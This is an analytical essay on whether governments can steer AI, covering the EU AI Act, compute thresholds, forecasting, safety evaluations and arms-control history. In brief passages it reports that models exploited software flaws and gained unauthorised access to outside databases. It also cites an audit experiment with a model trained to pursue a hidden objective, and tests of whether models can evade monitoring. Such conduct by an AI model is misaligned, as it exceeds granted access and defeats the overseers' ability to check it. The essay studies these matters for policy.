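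Engineers call this feedback, because the result of an action feeds into the next one. It is what distinguishes steering from planning. Koselleck's thesis that plans and outcomes always diverge is no objection to steering, since feedback responds to such gaps, just as a thermostat acts only when the temperature differs from its setting. Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge also matters less, because a government can respond to an invention after it appears. Even Luhmann's account of setting signals and revising them comes close to feedback, and Buchinger's *Innovationspolitik aus systemtheoretischer Sicht* (2005) uses Luhmann's theory to build a cyclical model of how governments steer technological innovation.

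American policy on leaded petrol eventually worked in this way. The Environmental Protection Agency began to limit lead in petrol in the 1970s. A national health survey found that the average level of lead in people's blood fell by about 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, in step with the lead in petrol. In 1982 the agency was considering looser limits for refiners, but the blood tests helped persuade it to tighten them instead. In 1985 it ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol by about 90 per cent by the following January. By around 1990 the average level in people's blood was 78 per cent lower than in the late 1970s. Nobody needed to forecast this fall, but the country had gone without such measurements for half a century after Yandell Henderson's warning.

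### When feedback fails

Feedback requires four things, any of which can be missing: a measurable signal, a way to change it, enough time to correct mistakes, and mistakes that can be reversed.

Firms may falsify the signal. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million of its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. Researchers in West Virginia had exposed the discrepancy by measuring cars in normal traffic. Better measurement can therefore repair a bad signal, but only for harms that somebody has thought of measuring. A ministry has no instrument for measuring how far a new medium has weakened people's trust in one another.

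A lever can be too weak. If the boiler in the example produces at most 5,000 watts, the house will only reach 15 degrees on a night of minus 10, however accurate the thermostat is. Governments face this limit when firms can move abroad or when an industry can block a law. People also adapt to how a lever is used. Mayntz and Scharpf report that when governments proved able to steer the economy, unions in many countries pressed for excessive wage rises and voters came to expect ever more generous public services. This contributed to the inflation of the 1970s, which the old methods could not stop.

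Delay can make correction harmful. Suppose a council wants 1,000 cars a day in its town centre and has 1,100. It changes the parking charge every three months, but each count reaches it three months late. The first increase removes the 100 extra cars. The next count still dates from before the increase, so the council raises the charge again, leaving the centre 100 cars short. If it keeps correcting the whole reported gap, traffic will swing indefinitely between 100 cars too many and 100 too few. If it corrects only a quarter of the gap each time, the excess falls smoothly from 100 to 75, 50, 31, 19 and 11 cars over fifteen months. The council therefore has to correct slowly when its information is late, and it will succeed only if drivers' habits change even more slowly.

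Some mistakes cannot be undone. The cane toads are still in Australia, and children whom lead harmed before 1985 did not recover when lead levels in petrol fell. Correcting a policy after seeing its effects cannot repair such harm. Where a single error could be irreversible, a government needs to set a limit beforehand. Choosing that limit still takes some foresight, though a rough idea of what is dangerous may be enough.

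### Governments that build technology

Governments react to technologies that other people make, but they also pay for technologies, buy them and write laws that call for them, which gives them influence much earlier. Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm make this argument about AI in *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023). They criticize what the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff calls the "law-lag narrative", in which technology moves ahead while lawmakers try to catch up. In their view, governments created the technology that now seems to have escaped their control.

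Doezema and Frahm list national AI strategies published since 2017, including those of Canada and France, as well as British tax breaks for AI companies. In May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes, with Google, Amazon and Intel among the partners. Doezema and Frahm also draw on the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who showed in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that the American government was often behind the most radical innovations.

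Their figures are better evidence that governments encouraged the AI industry than that they built it. In the same year, Microsoft reportedly invested about 10 billion dollars in OpenAI, roughly seventy times what the foundation was spending on its institutes. The earlier history of computer chips supports them better. In 1962 the American government bought practically every integrated circuit made, mostly for missiles and spacecraft, at about 50 dollars each. By 1968 it was buying little more than a third of them, and the average price had fallen to just over 2 dollars. Private customers could afford integrated circuits only after the government had paid for the expensive early ones, and today's AI runs on later versions of the same technology.

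Laws can also bring a technology into use. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by about 90 per cent within five years. The companies objected that they had no way of doing so, but they then fitted catalytic converters and met the full targets about six years late. Because lead ruins a converter, the Environmental Protection Agency also made most large petrol stations sell unleaded fuel. Congress set the targets and left the choice of device to the carmakers, who knew more about engines. This division of labour is compatible with Hayek's argument about local knowledge.

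Building a technology is still different from steering it. The American defence department paid for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, largely so that researchers could use one another's computers, but by 1973 about three quarters of the network's traffic was e-mail. In Bayertz's terms, the government caused the internet but shaped only part of it, much as Prussia promoted industry and then lost control of it.

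A government that promotes a technology may be reluctant to restrain it. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated American nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. The state's role in creating AI therefore does not refute the claim that its rules come too late, because a government can fund a technology long before it writes safety rules for it.

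Doezema and Frahm are more convincing when they say that the law-lag narrative hides choices. If AI simply arrived, the public could discuss only how to cope with it, but taxpayers who are helping to pay for it can also ask whether they want it, and for what. Public funding also eases Collingridge's dilemma a little, because an agency can pay for several competing designs and stop supporting one long before whole cities depend on it.

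### Who chooses the design?

Whether such choices are democratic depends on who makes them. The New Atlantis reports that at least 26 of the 52 members of the European Union's expert group on AI had ties to large technology companies. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg has argued for decades that the public should take part in designing technology itself. He thinks several designs would usually work, and the one chosen reflects the interests of the people who had a say.

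American steamboats are one of his examples. Their boilers kept exploding and killed or injured thousands of people before Congress passed an effective safety law in 1852. Engineers had known how to make stronger boilers, but owners had little reason to pay for them. After the law, safety was part of what everyone meant by a good boiler, and the earlier design no longer looked efficient. Another example is Minitel, the free terminals that the French telephone service gave its subscribers in the 1980s so that they could look up numbers and other information. Users began chatting with strangers on the system, and this became one of its main uses.

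These cases show that people outside a company or ministry can change a technology. In both, though, they did so after it had spread, so the cases are better examples of correction than of participation in the original design. They also leave out disagreement, such as when passengers and shipowners wanted different boilers and Congress had to decide between them. Participation therefore requires a procedure for settling disputes as well as an invitation to take part.

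Heidegger's followers object more fundamentally. According to Michel (2017), in *Future questions*, Feenberg mainly criticizes Heidegger for offering no alternative to the technological outlook. In Feenberg's view, Heidegger thought this outlook affects every aspect of society, so he could not distinguish good effects of technology from bad ones, and his thought offers nothing to people who want to change things. Michel replies that artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and molecular biology increasingly draw democratic politics into the technological outlook. Citizens who help to design a technology still treat the world as material to arrange, so their participation is part of the problem and cannot correct it.

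Michel grants that political intervention remains possible, which is most of what Feenberg needs for his argument. A safe boiler makes steamboat passengers better off even if everyone on board regards the river as a transport route. People can also use politics to leave things alone. American law, for example, has protected certain rivers from dams since 1968. Heidegger would probably have answered that a protected river remains stock for the holiday industry, but voters still have to choose whether to dam it.

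The objection is stronger when a consultation covers only how to introduce a technology, because participants can then improve it but not reject it. An assembly that may say no, as Austrian voters did to their nuclear power station, does not have this defect.

Michel's examples also raise a difficulty that boilers did not. Unlike a boiler, which has little influence on what passengers want, an AI system that people talk to every day may influence what they later ask of it. A survey of a product's most devoted users may therefore measure satisfaction that the product itself has produced. A government that relies on public judgement to correct a technology would do well to consult people who have stopped using it or never started.

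## Whether rules for AI can keep pace with it

Governments can steer a technology only if they can correct a rule before the technology it governs has changed beyond recognition. AI is a hard case of this pacing problem because models improve within months, while legislation usually takes years. The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, is a good test. The 2021 draft set out what the law would regulate, and later events showed what it had missed.

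### What the drafters expected

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, in a draft that sorted AI systems by their use. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants, mark exams, assess credit or help the police, would have to test and document them. Makers of chatbots would only have to tell users they were talking to a machine. These duties depended on a system's "intended purpose", as its maker described it.

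The Commission expected new high-risk uses to emerge, so it reserved the power to add them later without a new law, though only within eight areas that the proposal listed. It did not anticipate a product with no particular purpose. People can use the same language model to draft a letter, write software or ask about a rash, and its maker cannot say in advance which they will do.

National governments noticed the gap early. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, where the member states negotiate laws, put an article on general-purpose AI into its draft. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament added its own rules for what it called foundation models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models, and the negotiators reached a compromise only on the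 night of 8 December. It gave general-purpose models their own chapter, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

| What the 2021 proposal provided for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Duties that follow a system's intended purpose | The most important products had no single purpose, and lawmakers added a chapter for them |
| Strict duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | Lawmakers kept most of the list but postponed the duties |
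| Labels on deepfakes | Lawmakers kept the labels and in 2026 also banned systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent |
| Full application 24 months after entry into force | The main high-risk duties will apply after 40 months |

The Union was partly lucky that ChatGPT appeared while the bill was still being negotiated, because Parliament and Council could respond to it in the same law. If the Commission had proposed the act two years earlier, Parliament and Council might well have passed it without the chapter that now covers the most capable models.

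Disagreement took up much of the time. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite Bakiner's 2023 analysis of 302 responses to the draft, in which respondents differed over how far law can or should guide technology, a question that a faster legislature would still have had to settle.

### Why the dates moved

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the duties for AI uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original August 2026 deadline.

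In the recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, the lawmakers attribute the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up supervisory authorities. They do not list advances in AI as a reason. A company selling the kind of hiring system the Commission had in mind in 2021 would have faced the same missing standards, so the postponement is better evidence of slow administration than of rapid advances in AI.

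The delay also has a lasting effect, because a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date may keep selling the same type without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This favours old designs, though AI products change so often that many will lose the exemption.

The same regulation includes a much quicker correction, the ban on sexual images (see table). It covers systems built to make such images, as well as any system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them when its provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Because lawmakers defined the offence by its result, the ban will not become outdated when developers change their methods. The Commission proposed the amending law in November 2025, and Parliament and Council adopted it within eight months, whereas the original Act took them more than three years. Correcting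 an existing law can evidently be much easier than writing a new one.

### A line counted in operations

The chapter on general-purpose models relies on a legal threshold for the amount of computation used in training. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Developers of these models have to test them for dangerous abilities, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training one at this scale costs tens of millions.

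A threshold of this kind eases Collingridge's dilemma, because regulators can apply it early. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, but its developer has to reserve the computers beforehand. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the Act's recitals, developers should know before training ends that they will cross the line. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a developer above the line can rebut the presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if it is equally capable.

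The weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score per model. They then compared models of different sizes that Meta had built by the same recipe, to find out how much capability extra computing buys on its own. They credited the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms. Their formula is

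C = k log F + b,

where C is capability, F is the number of operations, k is the return on extra computing and b is the quality of the algorithms. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the operations needed for a given capability fall each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

If the computation needed to train a model with given abilities fell sixfold each year, abilities that take 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year. After some 15 months, a company could train a model with the same abilities and stay below the European threshold of 10²⁵.

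The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues could measure k only for three generations of Meta's Llama models, which gave yearly gains of about fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. A fourfold yearly gain would lengthen the 15 months to 20, and a fiftyfold gain would shorten them to seven. A second method, which follows the models with the best algorithms, gave a central estimate of ninefold a year, or just under 13 months. These figures all depend on the assumption that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, which Ho and colleagues had too little data to test.

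Even so, if the central estimate is right, a rule about computing addresses only part of what drives AI progress. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on the capability scale, and roughly 0.3 of that would have come from better algorithms with no increase in computing.

AI progress has also accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a later investigation by the evaluation group METR of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If efficiency gains also doubled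 in pace, from sixfold to thirty-sixfold a year, the 15 months would shrink to less than eight.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret. An exception came in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that, according to Kaplan, most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many of them with far fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier.

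This makes the problem harder than Ho and colleagues' calculation suggests. Their rate describes how soon others could cheaply reproduce what the leading models can do, but Anthropic's figures show that a model can be among the leaders when it is released and still be below 10²⁶. The online commenter backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the count includes the later stages of training. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed that threshold.

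California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that relying on this threshold alone can miss capable models. In ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he also says that it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, although McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other companies.

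David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks a federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Lawmakers can largely meet this objection by adding a revenue test, as California does by reserving its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks also put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs. He and Anthropic may be talking about different models, but outsiders cannot tell, and a legislature that sets a threshold without access to the companies' records is partly guessing.

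### Moving the line

Legal thresholds can be changed. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the European threshold when necessary, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Parliament and Council have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. Even the extended period is shorter than the 15 months. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

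It is harder to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with smaller training runs, which is a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware makes large runs cheaper, so more developers cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the rules are meant to cover only the leaders. When the negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was one of very few models above it. By mid-2025 companies had trained more than thirty such models.

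If the Commission lowered its compute threshold sixfold a year to keep covering the same level of capability, the threshold would fall from 10²⁵ to 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year and to 2.8 × 10²³ after two. That is slightly less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and many firms and some universities could afford it. The regulator would nominally keep up with the technology, but it would have to supervise more and more developers, most of them building harmless products.

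The Commission's stated aim is more modest. It says that the set of covered models may change with the state of the art and as society adapts to more advanced ones. On this view, a government watches each new ability closely while only a few companies have it, and uses the time to prepare for when everyone does. For example, banks and hospitals could use a model that finds software flaws to repair their systems before attackers get an equally good one. A threshold can provide that time, but 15 months may be too short for a hospital that replaces its computers every ten years.

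### Measuring something else

If computing power is a poor proxy for a model's ability, a legislator could look for a better one. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text at the end of its first stage of training. A lower loss means better prediction. He proposes it as a voluntary limit for companies, but a law could use the same measure.

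Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Companies now also train their models with reinforcement learning, in which the models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. The loss figure does not reflect this second stage. According to ITHome, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects companies to manipulate the loss figure once it has consequences for them.

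Computing has a similar defect as a measure of risk. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Epoch AI that OpenAI used less computing to pretrain GPT-5 than to pretrain its predecessor. Regulators who relied only on the amount of pretraining computing would have thought the newer model less of a concern.

Tests of ability are more direct, but they become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a broad exam for language models, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent. According to Understanding AI, GPT-4 scored 86.4, and scores stopped rising soon after 90 because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. A law covering models that scored above 80 would have applied to none in 2020 and to nearly all the leading ones a few years later.

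Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. The European law is already closer to this than a fixed numerical threshold would be, because the Commission can override its threshold in both directions. That flexibility depends on officials who can judge a new model within weeks, and the Union has been slow to set up even ordinary supervision of hiring software.

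### Nineteen days in June

Governments can act very quickly when they already have the power they need. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in October 2026 that the result was a licensing system in practice.

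The episode is strong evidence against the claim that the state can never keep pace with technology. The state needed neither a new law nor a forecast of what the models would be able to do. But its intervention worked because the models ran on computers that an American company controlled. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its files, and the best downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones.

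Acting quickly also had the drawback that Van Kersbergen describes when democracies bypass their own procedures to act in time. By early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to disclose how its testing framework works. As a result, developers cannot tell which ability would lead to a withdrawal, voters cannot judge whether the June decision was right, and it is difficult for anyone else to find the officials' mistakes.

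### Where adoption is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that rules have to keep up with the models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Adoption can go only as fast as people and organisations change their habits. Factories took around forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give policy time to follow.

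They think adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that an American software company sold to hospitals. It missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals that have been through this will test the next tool more carefully, however well it performs in the laboratory.

This argument fits the European duties for high-risk uses well. Employers, banks and police forces buy slowly, and a regulator can inspect them, so starting the duties in 2027 instead of 2026 is more a nuisance than a disaster. The argument fits two other cases badly. Criminals can use a new model to break into a company's network without waiting for procurement approval. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside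 databases. And when an AI company uses its own models to build their successors, the inventor and the adopter are the same firm, so there is hardly any delay between invention and adoption. METR's finding about research at Anthropic concerns this use.

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right about most uses of AI but too confident about some of the most dangerous ones. The dispute is about how many serious harms can reach people only through slow institutions.

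### What forecasters can do

Better foresight would let governments start work on rules earlier, and AI has become much better at forecasting. In December 2026, Ben Wilson of the forecasting site Metaculus published *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. On questions from May to August, the professionals were statistically tied with the AI systems, leading by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

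These contests test a narrower skill than planning requires. Their questions have fixed wording and an answer within months, and forecasters can learn from their scores. Planners have to decide which questions to ask. In 2021, for example, the Commission's officials wrote a law that hardly addressed the possibility of a general-purpose chatbot. Plans also combine many forecasts. A plan that needs ten independent steps to succeed, each with a 90 per cent chance, has about a 35 per cent chance of success. And a government's decisions change what it is trying to predict, because companies will adjust their training runs to whatever threshold it announces.

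Even developers cannot foresee many of their models' important abilities. Pachocki writes of his company's models that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which level of loss, a measure of a model's error. Skills in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged as the loss fell below 0.8. Although the loss itself declined fairly steadily, this uncertainty about abilities is a concrete case of Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge.

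Forecasters, human or artificial, could still help governments steer AI. Every three months, a regulator could ask them how many models will exceed the threshold within a year, or how likely a model below it is to reach a specified capability. These questions have clear answers and short deadlines, and the forecasts would help officials decide when to start amending the threshold.

### Whether anyone would notice

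A regulator who reacts quickly still needs to know when something has gone wrong, and this may be the weakest point. Ziosi and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which acting early can entrench bad rules and waiting can expose people to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way out, because it makes companies disclose how they manage risks and lets public bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Such laws can be useful before anyone knows what the right safety rules are, provided the disclosures contain real evidence.

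In October 2026, METR reviewed one such claim, Anthropic's statement that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

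That doubt affects how reliable a reassuring result is. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and an evaluation clears 72 of the 80 safe ones. If it also clears 2 of the dangerous ones, a cleared model has about a 3 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it clears 12, the chance is about 14 per cent, not far below the 20 per cent chance before the test. An evaluator who does not know how often dangerous models pass cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

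METR's reason for reassurance is also temporary, because the abilities that were too limited in July 2026 will grow. Safeguards would then have to provide the protection that those limits provided before.

### What would settle it

To partly measure whether its rules are keeping pace, the Commission could list each year the models that match the weakest model it treats as a systemic risk, and publish the share that its rules do not cover. If that share stays near zero, the power to amend and designate is fast enough. If it rises for several years while the threshold stays the same, the critics are right about compute, whatever the exact rate of efficiency gains. Developers would have to give regulators the training figures and test results for models below the threshold as well.

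The argument about adoption depends on how long after its release a new ability first causes serious harm in each sector. If that took several years in hospitals but only a few weeks in cybersecurity, there would be time to legislate for hospitals after the technology arrived, but cybersecurity would have to rely on standing powers, like those used in June.

Experiments can test how well auditors detect hidden problems in AI models. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but had no access to its inner workings or training data, failed. A regulator could repeat the exercise on every new generation of models, mixing altered models with normal ones, and publish how many the auditors catch. An evaluator's finding of low risk would then have a known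 error rate. If that rate rose as the models improved, the regulator would know before relying on the next report.

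## Whether rivals can agree to hold a technology back

A regulator that could test every model at home would still govern only the companies within its reach. The founders of Mechanize and, more cautiously, Dafoe think whoever holds back loses out to competitors. If that is always so, a country that slows down a dangerous technology leaves it for someone else to develop, however good its rules are.

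### Two rivals and one decision

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race for a technology or pause. The table shows what one of them gains in each case.

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 4 | 1 |

A side that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does, so both race and each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause doesn't help, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

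Now suppose inspectors have a probability p of catching a country that races, and that a country they catch loses 2, for instance through sanctions. Racing is then worth 4 − 2p against a rival that pauses and 1 − 2p against one that races, while pausing is still worth 3 and 0. Pausing is better in both cases once p exceeds one half. In general, pausing is better when p exceeds the extra gain from racing divided by the penalty. If racing brought 3 more than pausing and the penalty stayed at 2, even certain detection would not make pausing the better choice.

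The model leaves out who would impose the penalty, a serious gap when the cheat is a great power. It also assumes inspectors never accuse an innocent country. If they do so with probability f, pausing also carries an expected penalty of 2f, so p must exceed f by more than one half.

Most rivals also meet more than once. If each side would respond to a violation by racing from then on, a cheat gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round. With these numbers, pausing is the better choice when the chance of another round is above one third, even without inspectors' penalties. But this works only if there is a later round that matters, and people who expect the first country with superintelligent AI to gain a permanent lead think there may not be one.

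The danger of the technology itself changes the game more. Suppose that racing, by one side or both, has a probability q of causing an accident that leaves each side 10 worse off. Racing against a rival that pauses is then worth 4 − 10q, which is less than the 3 from pausing too if q is above 10 per cent. Racing is still better against a rival that is racing anyway, provided a second racer adds nothing to the danger. Each side will then do what it expects the other to do. Inspections could help even without a penalty, since each side would need only reassurance that the other is pausing.

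Some leaders may also prefer an open race to a joint pause, perhaps because they are confident of winning. They would have no reason to sign a treaty, however good the inspections.

### Fewer bombs than Kennedy feared

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues that societies have held technologies back more often than people assume. Such cases are easy to overlook, since a weapon nobody built leaves little for historians to study. Nuclear weapons are a harder test of restraint, because every government knew what they could do.

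At a press conference on 21 March 1963, President Kennedy said he feared that there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970, up from four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975 six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel probably had weapons without having tested any. Today nine states have nuclear weapons.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire the bomb and received access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The five have not disarmed either, although the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000.

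Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can check compliance with the treaty because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and take large plants to make. Their checks were not reliable at first. Iraq hid a weapons programme from them until its defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, and the agency then gained wider powers.

The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries built nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan lived under American protection, and the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to give up their programmes. For many other governments, a bomb would have cost a great deal and brought little benefit. In the model's terms, racing was worth less to most countries than Kennedy had supposed. Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons as a technology that efforts at restraint failed to contain, but that is true only of the few countries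 with the strongest reasons to want them.

### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal and that poorer states could easily copy them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The convention has no inspectors, and a government that suspects another of breaking it can only complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

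The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, worked on diseases such as anthrax and plague. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had no insider's account until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

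In the model, the chance of being caught (p) was close to zero, so no realistic penalty would have deterred the Soviet leaders. Suspicion also played a part. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspectors, the Americans could not have proved that they weren't.

From 1995 negotiators worked on an inspection system for the ban on biological weapons, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats and could expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. As far as anyone knows, most countries have still kept to the ban, probably because they never saw much use for the weapons.

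### Why the ozone treaty worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the industrial countries' use of CFCs by the end of the century.

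Governments went much further under the Montreal Protocol than they had planned. Industrial countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996, and about 99 per cent of the substances the protocol covers have now been phased out worldwide. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover by about 2066. Koselleck would still have found a gap between plan and outcome. Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with other gases that warm the climate, and governments had to agree limits on those in 2016.

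Countries had unusually good incentives to cut CFCs. American officials estimated that cuts would prevent so many skin cancers that they would benefit the United States far more than they cost, even if no other country joined in. The United States, the largest producer, therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Chemical companies could sell substitutes. Members of the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1991 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

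Verification was also easy, because CFCs mix into the air, so monitors could detect a violation without entering a factory. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. A year later another team traced much of the increase to eastern China. China tightened enforcement, and the emissions fell.

### What AI has in common with germs

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a more general explanation of when arms control works. They argue that it depends on how easily inspectors can distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology, and on how widely the technology is integrated into a country's economy and armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors need to see a great deal, which reveals other secrets if the technology is widely integrated. Agreement is hardest to reach when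 both problems occur.

Germs have both problems, as the American objections of 2001 show, and AI seems to have them too. The same data centre can train a model for cyberattacks one week and serve hospital software the next, and a full inspection would expose the methods that companies most want to hide. But the most capable models need very large numbers of advanced chips, which few factories can make and which use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could count chips much as they count kilograms of uranium.

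In an earlier article, *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), Maas argued from nuclear history that shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can push governments towards agreements. A group of this kind now exists in AI. More than 1,300 employees across every leading American AI company have signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Fist and Khan discuss the letter at length in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

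### Companies that held back

The companies' conduct in 2026 shows how strong the pressure to race is. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. By June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, it was offering to slow down only if every rival did the same. The blog's writer called this a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep. Under the model, one would expect these moves from a company that fears pausing alone.

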